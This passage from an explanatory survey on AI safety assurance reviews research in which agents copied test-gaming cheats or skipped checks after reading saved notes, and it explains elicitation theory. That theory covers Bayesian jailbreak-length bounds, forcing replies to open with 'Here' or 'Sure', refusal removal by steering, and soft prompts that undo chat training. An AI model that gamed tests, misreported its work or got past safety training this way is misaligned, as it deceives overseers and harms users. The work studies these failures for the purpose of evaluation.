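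The way models receive an update may also matter. In a smaller set of 24 scenarios, updates came as readings from sensors or monitoring software. For example, a process on a file server looks like a routine archiving job until a monitor shows that it is encrypting thousands of files. Models from six families rarely stuck with the outdated action in these scenarios. However, the two sets also differ in other ways. Choosing from a list is also easier than noticing the change while carrying out a task.

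### Do newer models shift less?

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing the cheat.

A similar experiment produced a different ranking. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models to cheat and showed their code to other models as a teammate's work. Claude Opus 4.7 copied one type of cheat in 52–85% of its submissions, depending on how many samples it saw. The newer Opus 5 copied it in 15–17%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. Hu and colleagues point out that a low figure can mean that a model did not recognize the cheat or could not reproduce it. That probably doesn't explain Opus 5.5's result in Vaid's study, since it identified the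 faulty test every time.

Liang and colleagues found that newer Claude models were sometimes easier to influence, whereas these two studies might suggest a steady increase in resistance. Liang's team had agents repair outdated tests, which was the right thing to do, and then gave them programming problems that the agents could pass only by violating the specification. Notes from the repairs raised cheating by 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6, 16 for Sonnet 5, 19 for Opus 4.7 and 45 for Opus 4.8, so the newer model in each pair shifted more. The cheating rate of Fable 5, the strongest model tested, rose only from 18% to 19%.

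Fable 5 was not stable in another part of the study, however. Users described being hurt by feedback that had not pointed out their errors, and the agents saved notes about this. With those notes in its context, Fable 5 claimed to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without them. A model's stability in one test is therefore weak evidence of stability in another, even when both involve saved notes.

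### Contexts that improve safety

Context can also make a model safer. Liu, Wang and colleagues added a system prompt telling Gemini to treat the harmful material as untrusted evidence. The share of misaligned replies fell from 40–56% to zero in four conditions, with 105 replies in each. They did not test the prompt against attackers who adapt to it.

Similar instructions did less to counter the effects of memory. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories only as references, which raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. When Liu, Yu and colleagues added a similar warning, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses fell from 100% to zero in sales but stayed at 100% in service. Two other models did slightly worse in sales with the warning.

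Warnings from teammates worked well in Vaid's experiments if they came early. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two. When the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Material that nobody wrote as a safeguard can also make models behave more safely. Liu, Yu and colleagues let agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents could rewrite the file containing their core instructions. The researchers gave one of the rewritten files to four models and tested them on 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for one model, from 7 to 4 for another, and by one for each of the other two. Many popular posts on the network discussed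 security, which may explain the improvement.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues found the opposite on the same platform when they filled agents' memories with routine exchanges between developers. As the memories grew, agents exposed passwords and other credentials more often. The contrast suggests that what an agent reads matters more than whether it has a memory, although the two studies also measured different kinds of failure.

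### Would this happen in ordinary use?

Some of these contexts are unlikely to arise by accident, since few products present a model with a series of reckless answers as its own and ask for more in the same style. Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested a more typical kind of product, one that searches a document collection. As long as the prompt presented the retrieved documents as evidence, Gemini gave unsafe answers to only 1.0% of finance questions and 2.6% of sports questions, even though harmful documents made up 26% of the finance material and 46% of the sports material.

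The memory experiments start from more ordinary events. Users tell assistants to stop asking for confirmation, and agents save such preferences. A project's instructions might well include a note that passing code will be accepted. The researchers then add a contrived situation, either a payment with a hidden problem or a test that no legitimate program can pass. These experiments show what a model does when the ordinary event and the contrived situation occur together, but not how often that happens.

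Al-Tawaha and colleagues come closest to testing ordinary requests. Their main violation rates are higher than a typical user would see, because they used requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot run. They also tested a random sample of harmless requests, and the rates were lower but still rose as memory accumulated.

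## Can a prompt make a model produce anything?

Whether some prompt can make a model produce a given output depends on how the model responds to prompts, not just on how many prompts there are. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, but a program that answers "yes" to everything accepts just as many and produces only one output.

A model's reachable set consists of the outputs or behaviors that some allowed input can make it produce. This set matters most for claims that a model is safe in every context, because a single allowed context can make such a claim false.

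When a language model samples its next token at random, every token in the vocabulary has a probability above zero. In principle, the model could write anything after any prompt, including a recipe for nerve gas after "Good morning", but the chance may be far too small to matter. Theorists therefore usually ask whether some prompt makes a behavior probable, or makes an output the model's single most likely one. The elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled response to a given prompt shows the behavior in question.

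### Steering a model by one token

Control theory studies whether a controller can bring a machine, such as an aircraft on autopilot, into a desired state. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models in *What's the Magic Word?*. In their setup, part of the input is fixed, such as the beginning of an encyclopedia article, and the controller can add a prompt to it. The model always picks the most likely next token, so the same input gives the same output. For a fixed text *x₀*, the reachable output set R(x₀) contains every output *y* that the model produces for at least one prompt. Rᵏ(x₀) contains the outputs that can be reached with prompts of at most *k* tokens.

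Nobody can try every prompt, so Bhargava and colleagues also defined a measure for use on a sample of cases. Given a collection of pairs of a fixed text *x₀* and a target output *y*, a model is k-ε controllable if

Pr[y ∉ Rᵏ(x₀)] ≤ ε.

In words, if you draw a pair at random, the chance that no prompt of up to *k* tokens reaches the target is at most ε. (This ε is unrelated to the acceptable level of risk in earlier formulas.) If a model is k-ε controllable with *k* = 10 and ε = 0.03, prompts of up to ten tokens can reach at least 97% of the targets.

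The experiments used short passages from Wikipedia. For each one, the researchers searched for a prompt that, when placed in front of the passage, would make the model produce a chosen token right after the passage.

| Target token | Share reached with up to 10 prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that really comes next in the article | At least 97% in all three models |
| One of the 75 tokens the model rated most likely | At least 85% in all three models |
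| A token drawn at random from the model's whole ranking | 46% in Falcon-7b |

The first result is the least surprising, because training pushes the correct next token toward the top of the ranking. The 75 most likely tokens make up only about 0.1% of Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536, so the second result also covers a small part of what the model could write. Random targets are the best test of whether a prompt can produce anything, and the search failed for more than half of them. The search may have missed prompts that work, so more tokens could be reachable than these figures show.

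Among the random targets that the search reached, a token's original rank had little to do with how long the prompt had to be. A prompt of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. An evaluator who finds that an output is very improbable after ordinary text can't infer that it is hard to reach.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit in the other direction, for a single attention layer. On its own, the fixed text would give the layer a certain output at each position *i*. Part of that output may point away from the desired one, and the prompt has to cancel this part. If *dᵢ* is its size, the desired output is unreachable whenever, at any position,

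dᵢ > kγᵢ,

where *γᵢ* depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest size that the prompt's vectors can have. The right-hand side grows with *k*, so the bound rules out less and less as prompts get longer. It also applies to one layer, and a whole model has many layers with other components between them.

The three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, are small and old by current standards, and every target was a single token. Steering a model through a complete harmful answer is a much larger task, but one token can matter a great deal if it makes a reply open with "Sure" instead of "Sorry".

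The prompts in these experiments did not have to make sense to a person. Earlier the same year, in *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) had considered only meaningful sentences, which they describe as ones a person could have spoken and would understand. They define a meaning as a class of sentences that are equivalent under some classifier. They argue that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though perhaps with only a small probability, and they derive conditions under which a chatbot can do so almost certainly. The argument relies on their assumptions about well-trained models, and they present it as a provisional first attempt.

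Leaving out gibberish is reasonable for a claim about ordinary users, whose messages mostly make sense, but attackers can type anything. Soatto and colleagues also point out that designers can intervene during text generation to keep the model away from unwanted states, much as a robot's planning software steers around obstacles. A product can therefore have a smaller reachable set than the model inside it.

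### Bringing out a rare behavior

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) studies kinds of behavior instead of exact outputs. Its framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for a behavior such as politeness. It measures a model's behavior after a prompt by the average score of the sentence that follows.

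They write the model's probability distribution over texts, P, as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Imagine a rude writer and a polite writer, with a weighted coin deciding which of them writes the whole text. You don't know how the coin landed, but the text so far gives you evidence. Three numbers describe the situation:

- **α** is the weight of the ill-behaved component before there is any prompt. In a model with good safety training, it is very small.
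- **β** measures how quickly text from the ill-behaved component gives itself away. After any number of sentences sampled from P₋, the next one has a certain probability under P₋ and another under P₊. The logarithm of the first divided by the second must be greater than β on average.
- **γ** is a negative number that measures how bad the ill-behaved component is. Its average score must be γ or lower after every possible prompt.

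The main theorem assumes that α is above zero and that these conditions hold. Then for any ε > 0, however small, there is a prompt after which the average score of the whole model is below γ + ε. The length of the prompt, counted in sentences, is

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4),

with natural logarithms.

The reason is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. The odds in favor of the ill-behaved component start at α/(1 − α). Each sentence of the prompt multiplies them by its probability under P₋ divided by its probability under P₊. If we take logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition, and each sentence typical of the ill-behaved component adds at least β to the expected log-odds. After *n* such sentences, the expected log-odds are at least

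log(α/(1 − α)) + nβ.

Suppose α is one in a million. The log-odds then start at −13.8, and about 13.8/β sentences bring them to zero, where the two components are equally likely. If β is 2, that takes seven sentences. The theorem's bound for bringing the average score within 0.1 of γ is 17.5/β sentences, or about nine for the same β.

In this model, making the ill-behaved component rarer through safety training only slightly lengthens the prompt needed to bring the behavior back, because that length depends on the logarithm of α. Making the component a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences, or three to four in the example. However rare the behavior becomes, a long enough prompt can bring it back unless training removes it completely.

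Wolf and colleagues extend the result to three common safeguards, with some further assumptions for the first two, and find that each makes the attack longer but doesn't rule it out. If the developer adds a system prompt encouraging good behavior, the attacker's prompt must grow roughly in proportion to its length. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker needs more text in total than with a single prompt. If the developer generates *n* answers and shows only the best, the attacker needs (log *n*)/β more sentences. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers therefore lengthens the attack no more than making the behavior a thousand times rarer would.

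### How realistic are the assumptions?

Describing a model as a mixture assumes very little, since any distribution can be split into a better part and a worse part. The theorem also assumes that the worse part stays bad after every prompt, which is a much stronger assumption. A persona that insults people in political arguments may answer civilly when someone asks the time. If the worse part can recover like this, the theorem no longer guarantees its result.

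The condition on β is also hard to meet, because ill-behaved text has to stay distinguishable from well-behaved text in every sentence. If the rude writer's later sentences look more and more like the polite writer's, each one adds less evidence and the prompt has to be longer.

Wolf and colleagues had no natural way to extract the two components from a real model, so they tested the theory with a stand-in. They trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, a model with safety training, to show the negative side of a trait called "agreeableness". Comparing the copy with the original gave a β of about 20. When they prompted the original with text sampled from the copy, the original's own answers became disagreeable after a few sentences, consistent with the theory's estimate of about three. A default aligning prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

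Across the tested behaviors, estimates of log 1/α ranged from 18 to 30, and estimates of β from 5 to 20. These ranges imply that one to six sentences would be enough to make the two components equally likely.

The experiment is decent evidence that the mechanism exists, but only for mild behaviors in one older model. The other behavior tested was hostility to immigration. Opinions and personality traits of this kind are common in the text that models learn from, but a model that never learned how to make a particular toxin has no component that could produce the instructions. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, and useful instructions for causing harm usually take many sentences.

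More recent results fit the theory less well. In the experiment by Liu, Wang and colleagues described earlier, long runs of reckless financial advice made Gemini refuse more often, whereas a model that simply added up the evidence would refuse less often as the run grew. This doesn't refute the theorem, since the researchers wrote the examples rather than sampling them from a component of Gemini. One possible explanation is that safety training includes many harmful prompts followed by refusals. A long run of harmful text would then be quite typical of the well-behaved component too, so it would be weaker evidence for the badly behaved one.

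Wolf and colleagues' measurements suggest that training could also have the opposite effect. Their estimate of β was five times as large for the chat version of Llama 2 as for the version without safety training. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behavior rarer but also make it stand out more, so that each bad sentence in a prompt has more effect.

### Some transformer, or the one we trained?

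Other proofs concern computation. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any calculation that a computer can, given enough time and memory. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that prompting is Turing-complete in the sense that a single transformer of finite size can calculate any function a computer can, given the right prompt for that function.

In this construction, the prompt is a program written with a vocabulary of just 23 tokens. Its instructions act on two long tapes of zeros and ones. Each instruction either moves along a tape, writes a digit, jumps to another instruction depending on the digit at the current position, or stops the program. The transformer carries out the instructions one at a time and writes each step into its output. It has no other memory, so it works out what is on the tapes by rereading this record.

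The proof shows that *some* transformer has this property, namely one whose weights Qiu and colleagues designed by hand to run these programs. A safety assurance is about a particular transformer whose weights came from training on human text, and the proof doesn't show whether that transformer can run them. Similarly, engineers can build a general-purpose computer out of transistors, but that doesn't mean a pocket calculator, which also contains transistors, can run any program. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, a simplified form of attention, and as much room for intermediate steps as the calculation needs.

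Two papers from 2026 replace the hand-built weights with random ones, so their results hold for almost every choice of weights. However, neither paper is about text prompts.

Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, proved that, with probability 1, a large enough transformer with random weights can imitate any transformer from a class with the same number of layers and attention heads (the parts of an attention layer that work in parallel). Imitating a particular transformer requires replacing the random transformer's embedding matrix, the table that turns each token into a vector. In a deployed language model, that table is part of the frozen weights, so a prompt cannot change it.

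The vectors in the table would also have to be enormous, with a length that grows as Hᴸ, where *H* is the number of heads and *L* the number of layers. With 12 of each, this factor alone is about nine trillion. The proof doesn't extend to standard layer normalization, which most practical transformers use.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that changing a soft prompt can make a network with a single attention layer and random weights approximate any function in a broad class of functions without sudden jumps. A soft prompt is a list of vectors that can contain any numbers and that go directly into the network, bypassing the table of tokens.

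Each vector in the soft prompt stores one example of an input and its correct answer. For a new input, attention gives the most weight to the stored examples closest to it, and the output is the weighted average of the stored answers. Adding examples improves the approximation. The network's weights need to meet only a mild condition, so special training is unnecessary.

A written prompt can't do the same, because it can use only the vectors of real tokens. The construction needs custom vectors, which get larger as the number of examples grows.

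### Does every output have an input?

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) contains the result that comes closest to covering trained language models. A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. On the real numbers, x³ is surjective, but x² is not, because x² is never negative.

Some weights prevent surjectivity. If they are all zero, for instance, a layer may give the same output for every input. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore call a type of network "almost always surjective" if, for all weights outside a set of measure zero, every output outside another set of measure zero has an input that produces it. A random draw from a continuous distribution has no chance of landing in a set of measure zero, just as a dart has no chance of hitting one exact point. They argue that training involves enough randomness to count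 as such a draw, so developers are extremely unlikely to end up with weights in the excluded set by accident.

For modern transformers, the result follows from a design called pre-layer normalization. Before a vector *x* enters an attention or feedforward layer, the network rescales it to a standard size. It then adds the layer's output to the original vector:

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x,

where *f* is the layer and LN is the normalization. Because everything that enters *f* has a limited size, everything that comes out does too. Call the maximum *M*.

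The argument is simplest when the block's input *x* is a single number instead of a vector. The output differs from *x* by at most *M*, so very large positive and negative inputs give very large positive and negative outputs. The output changes continuously in between, so it must pass through every value.

The same idea works for vectors. To produce a target *y*, we need an input that satisfies

x = y − f(LN(x)).

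The right-hand side is continuous and never further than *M* from *y*, so it maps the closed ball of radius *M* around *y* into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a map sends at least one point to itself, and that point is the input we need. A stack of surjective blocks is also surjective, so the result extends to all the transformer blocks together.

This argument works for any continuous layer, trained or untrained. The theorem is therefore very general, but this also limits what we can conclude from it about danger, because surjectivity comes from adding *x* back at the end, not from anything the model has learned. Jiang and Haghtalab show that standard attention without this design is not almost always surjective. They also point out that a function that returns its input unchanged is surjective but has no dangerous capabilities.

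### From vectors to words

The theorem lets the attacker choose any vector at every position in the input, but someone typing a prompt can choose only vectors that correspond to tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 vectors to choose from at each position, and they are isolated points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The vector that would produce a particular output may be far from all of them. The theorem also considers the outputs at all positions at once, whereas a chatbot writes one token, adds it to the context and continues from there. Jiang and Haghtalab say that for these reasons their theorems don't directly apply to attacks that use text prompts. Even if a suitable input exists, an attacker may not be able to find it.

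By controlling the input vectors directly, researchers got GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article published long after the model was trained. So getting a model to reproduce a text with very unusual inputs is only weak evidence that the text was in its training data.

The theorem is more directly relevant to systems that take continuous inputs. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that, for a common robot controller design, almost any sequence of actions has some sequence of observations that would cause it. But the proof allows observations to be any numbers, some of which may not correspond to anything a real sensor could detect.

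### Where does the harmful content come from?

If an attacker has to know an output before getting a model to produce it, they may not gain much from it. Jiang and Haghtalab give the example of asking a model to repeat a harmful text. The model may do so, but the attacker already had the text. Similarly, in Turing-complete prompting, a prompt that programs a transformer to print the design of a weapon has to contain the design or a method for working it out.

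Attackers gain more when a short prompt brings out something that is already in the weights. Many attacks try to make the model begin its reply with a phrase like "Sure, the answer is", because the model is then more likely to give the answer. The attacker needs to know only the opening. Jiang and Haghtalab suggest studying how much of an output an attacker has to know or fix in advance for this to work. Wolf and colleagues' theorem is also about prompts of this kind, since it assumes that the bad behavior is already present in the model.

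An output can also do harm without telling the attacker anything new. In Jiang and Haghtalab's drone example, an attacker may know exactly which flight path would cause a crash and only need to make the drone follow it. The same is true of a software agent with access to someone else's files. Anyone can look up the command that deletes them, but an attacker who gets the agent to issue it does real damage.

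## What can prompts not do?

If no prompt could bring out a particular harmful behavior, testers would not have to check for it one context at a time. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves several limits on what prompts can do. A hard prompt consists of real tokens, unlike the soft prompts described earlier.

In their setup, a task is a list of questions, each with one exact right answer. The same prompt goes in front of every question, and it solves the task if it makes the right answers probable enough. The prompt can be much longer than the answers, but only by a polynomial factor. For example, its length might be at most the square of the answers' length.

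### Tasks that no text prompt solves

Whatever the weights of such a transformer, there is a task that no prompt of this kind solves. The proof uses just two questions of equal length, whose answers share a long stretch of text and differ in the last token. There are only finitely many short prompts, and each makes only a few answers probable, so for some shared stretches no short prompt works.

For some pairs of questions, each with a chosen answer, no single prompt makes both answers more than 55% likely. Attention takes a weighted average over everything the model has read, and the model's fixed parameters limit how much weight any one token can get. As the surrounding text grows, the question's influence on the last token therefore shrinks toward zero, and the model treats the two questions almost alike.

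This limit depends on answers having no maximum length. If answer length is capped, prompts can make a transformer designed for a particular list of questions give any answers to those questions.

The universality theorems described earlier are compatible with this result. Some of them use soft prompts or replace the table of token vectors. Qiu and colleagues' Turing-complete transformer reads real tokens, but it uses a simplified form of attention and can write out intermediate steps before it answers. Yu and colleagues study transformers that use standard attention and must answer directly after the question.

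### Prompts that are too short or too long

When an answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt has little effect on the model's average loss per token. (The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it.) The prompt may change the opening a lot, but its influence fades as the answer goes on.

Ten-token prompts can also make only a tiny fraction of 1,000-token answers more likely than not. For a given question, each prompt can give at most one answer a probability above one half, and there are vastly more 1,000-token answers than ten-token prompts.

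Neither limit rules out a short attack. Suppose a model would almost certainly finish a harmful answer of 1,000 tokens after writing the first token, but writes that token only one time in a million. The loss on that token is 13.8, or about 0.014 per token averaged over the answer. The theorem does not rule out a short prompt that removes such a small average loss. The counting argument concerns exact wording, but an attacker could use any of a vast number of paraphrases of the harmful answer.

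The fading effect may matter more for safeguards. A system prompt that asks for caution is also short, so in theory its average influence declines over a very long output. The theorem does not establish how long a real model's output would have to be for this to happen.

A prompt that is far longer than the question and answer leaves the question little influence on the answer. If the prompt makes a certain answer likely for one question, it makes that answer almost as likely for every other question with the same length and last token, so it can't produce different answers to those questions. But this doesn't hinder an attacker who wants the same harmful output whatever the user asks.

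Yu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table shows how many problems each model solved on its first attempt.

| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | Llama-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| A general request for a strict, step-by-step proof | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| A hint taken from that problem's solution | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
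| The hints for all 90 problems together | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The general request didn't help, as the theory predicts for short prompts. The full set of hints worked less well than the right hint alone, and models sometimes applied an idea from the wrong problem. But the full set still worked much better than no prompt, so the question was still affecting the models' answers. A prompt long enough to stop the question from affecting the answer may not fit in any current context window.

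### Is a harmful prompt hard to find?

Yu and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A fast method for solving any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists.

The proof uses 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle where the goal is to determine whether some choice of true or false values for a set of variables meets every condition in a list. For each puzzle, Yu and colleagues build a transformer whose vocabulary includes one token per variable. Putting enough copies of a token into the prompt sets its variable to true. Apart from two cases that are easy to check, a suitable prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A program that could quickly determine whether a suitable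 prompt exists for any given transformer could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

This result offers little protection against attackers. It shows that some cases are hard, but it uses transformers built for the purpose, and a trained chatbot might be an easy case. Programs routinely solve large 3-SAT puzzles from industry even though the general problem is NP-complete. Yu and colleagues also point out that their hardness result for optimizing prompts covers only finding the best possible prompt, while practical search methods need only find one that is good enough. Bhargava and colleagues' search, described earlier, reached most of its targets with ten tokens or fewer.

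NP-completeness may hinder developers more than attackers. An attacker can check a guessed prompt by running the model. A developer who wants to prove that no prompt works has no equally simple check, because nobody knows a general way to write short proofs that such problems have no solution.

### Failures found by editing activations

Researchers also look for failures by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In activation steering, they add a vector to these numbers. To find a vector for refusal, for instance, they average the activations on harmful requests and subtract the average on harmless ones. Removing this vector can stop a model from refusing, and researchers often take that as evidence that its safety training is fragile.

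Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a failure caused by steering doesn't show that a prompt could cause the same failure. Only finitely many prompts fit into a context window, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. A steered activation would have to land exactly on one of these points to match a prompt. Mishra and colleagues prove that this has probability zero for a model trained in the ordinary way from random weights. Even if someone picks a steering vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely won't match at the next. Jiang and Haghtalab's surjectivity theorem is compatible with this result because it allows any input vectors, not just those of real tokens.

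The experiments used three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. An algorithm that recovers prompts from activations worked on normal activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. The nearest real tokens usually formed the original prompt, which produced the model's normal response.

However, a prompt can cause the same behavior as steering through a different internal state. When Mishra and colleagues showed a small Llama model 32 or 64 examples of harmful answers, it often stopped refusing, even though its activations had moved further from those produced by steering.

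Forcing replies to begin with the word "Here" raised the share of 572 harmful requests that Llama 3 8B Instruct did not refuse from 3.8% to 92.8%. Under steering, the share was 99.0%. A version with extra training against changes to its activations refused every request with or without "Here", but steering still stopped it from refusing 91.0% of them. These figures count replies without standard refusal phrases, so some of the replies may not have been useful to an attacker.

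A failure found by steering is therefore a good reason to look for a prompt that causes it, but not proof that one exists. If a model's weights are public, the failure matters even if no such prompt exists, because users can steer the model themselves.

The theorem also covers only exact matches. Moving an activation by a billionth in a random direction almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces, but the output would be practically the same. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered states come to those that prompts produce. Their proof does not cover quantization, which stores numbers at low precision and might make different states identical, though their tests on one quantized model gave similar results.

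Other evidence on near matches is mixed. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering Gemma 3 changed its activations no more than they normally vary between inputs. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), steering in a straight line pushed a model's predictions well away from the intended ones, while steering along the curve of its natural activations kept them closer.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found that later layers tend to pull disturbed activations back toward regions that ordinary text occupies. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusal and compliance have separate regions, and pushing the activation at a single token into the refusal region was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. If steering generally moves activations between regions that text can also reach, prompts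 will be able to cause more of the failures found by steering.

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, steering can exactly reproduce the effect of an added prompt on one attention head. They start with a prompt and construct a steering vector to match it. Evaluators would need to do the reverse, starting with a steering vector and finding a prompt that matches its effect on the whole model.

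### The software around the model

A model can read only one context window at a time, so when a text is too long to fit, other software has to select what the model reads. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that this software affects what a system can compute more than the transformer does. They object that most proofs of Turing completeness, including Qiu and colleagues', let the context window or the numerical precision grow with the length of the calculation. Such proofs describe a series of ever larger models, whereas a company deploys one model of fixed size.

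For a fixed model, they compare three ways of handling long texts:

| What the software does | What the system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a summary | At most what a computer with a fixed amount of memory can |
| Moves the window along the text and adds each new token at the end | What a computer can with memory proportional to the length of the input |
| Lets the model read and write external memory | Anything a computer can, given enough time and memory |

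With summaries, everything the system retains has to fit into one window. If two long documents lead to the same summary, the system can't tell them apart, so it can't reliably check whether two arbitrarily long texts are identical. In the second design, tokens that the model adds to the end of the text come back into the window later, so the text serves as memory.

These limits are too loose to rule out much harm. Even a small window can hold an enormous number of texts, and a command that deletes someone's files needs only a few tokens. But the limits show that the same weights can have a larger reachable set after a developer adds memory or a tool. Cui and colleagues note that if the software can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever transformer it contains. Anyone who claims that some behavior is unreachable therefore has to specify the software as well as the model.

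### Measuring how far away a behavior is

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes a way to measure how far a behavior lies from a model's ordinary use. The weights stay fixed while an algorithm trains a soft prompt of *n* vectors to bring out the behavior. If L(n) is the loss with the trained prompt and *T* is the highest acceptable loss, the "conditional distance" is

C = min{n : L(n) ≤ T},

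the smallest number of vectors that is enough. When there is no obvious threshold, Nordby looks for the length beyond which more vectors stop helping.

In small Pythia models, four vectors were enough to make a model repeat a one-token string almost perfectly. In the smallest model, chess move prediction kept improving up to about 512 vectors, but even the best model struggled to produce legal moves.

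Nordby also tried to undo the chat training of the model TinyLlama. With 64 vectors, the model's loss on ordinary text fell from 2.334 to 2.294, close to the 2.285 that the version without chat training reached with the same vector budget. The model could still hold a conversation, but it complied far more readily with questionable requests.

Training a soft prompt is a more powerful search than trying out text, so if a soft prompt with hundreds of vectors fails to produce an ability, that is some evidence that the model lacks it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the training can also fail. Nordby stopped most runs before they had finished improving, and in one task 64 vectors did worse than 16.

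A short distance doesn't show that text would work, because a vector can carry far more information than a token. A vector of 1,000 numbers with 16 bits each holds 16,000 bits, while a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17. In one example, Mishra and colleagues used a soft prompt of four vectors to make a model answer a hacking request with a fragment of network code. When they replaced the vectors with the nearest real tokens, the model refused.

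### Unreachable, hard to find, or reached by accident

For a safety assurance, it matters whether a harmful behavior is unreachable, reachable but hard to find, or likely to come up by accident. The limits on text prompts show that some outputs are unreachable, but they don't identify a harmful output that prompts can't reach. Developers have better grounds for calling an action unreachable when the system lacks the means to carry it out. For example, the tutoring app has no tool for sending email.

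If a prompt can produce a behavior but is hard to find, that difficulty offers protection only until someone finds a prompt that works. Others can then copy it with almost no effort. NP-completeness doesn't guarantee even this temporary protection, because it concerns only the worst case, and the harmful prompt for a particular model may still be one of the first things a user types.

Harmful behavior can happen by accident, without anyone searching for it. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, notes that agents saved after a minor chore later led them to skip important checks. How hard a behavior is to find is also a poor guide to how often it will occur in use. A program might quickly find a string of gibberish that defeats a model's safety training but that no customer would ever type. A harmful combination of stored notes might escape expert testers for months and still occur every day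 at one company.

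## What does testing a sample of deployment contexts show?

Evaluators can estimate how often a harmful behavior will occur by randomly sampling contexts from a product's use and counting the failures. Such a test can support the claim that a system is safe on average. The strength of this evidence depends on the sample size, the sampling method, and whether future use resembles the sampled use.

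### No failures in 1,000 tests

Suppose evaluators draw 1,000 contexts independently, sample one response in each, and find nothing harmful. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

At a failure rate of 0.3%, this chance is about 5%, and it is smaller at higher rates. Statisticians therefore call 0.3% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A system with that failure rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses.

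If *n* tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. To show at that confidence level that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, evaluators need about three million tests without a failure.

If some tests fail, evaluators can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability. Suppose they see *k* failures in *n* tests. The upper end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the rate at which *k* or more would. Two failures in 1,000 tests give an interval from about 0.02% to 0.72%. With no failures, the interval runs from zero to 0.37%. The upper end is a little above the 0.3% bound because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side.

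The 95% describes the method. If many teams ran such tests, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

That rate is the average of r(c), the chance of a harmful response in context *c*, over the distribution the evaluators sampled. The one bad school in the tutoring example raised this average to only 0.05%, so a test of 1,000 randomly chosen answers would have about a 61% chance of finding no failures.

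The calculation also requires independent draws. A thousand conversations from ten schools are weaker evidence than one conversation from each of a thousand schools, because pupils at the same school share the same course material.

### Certifying a distribution of conversations

To apply these formulas, evaluators need a precise description of the contexts they sample from. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such descriptions. A Lumos program generates a random prompt, sends it to the model, and passes the response to a judge, which may be a simple text search or another model. Lumos runs the program many times and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval from the results.

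One of their examples tests three-turn conversations. The programmer supplies a network of questions that might draw out harmful answers, with links between questions of similar meaning. The program picks the first question at random, then follows a link to choose each of the next two, and includes the whole conversation so far in each prompt. The conversation passes only if the judge finds all three answers safe. In a variant, the program chooses each next question based on the model's response, moving further from the harmful goal after a refusal and closer after an answer.

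Each conversation counts as one observation. A model's second answer in a conversation may depend on its first, but separate conversations remain independent, so the statistics can cover adaptation within a conversation.

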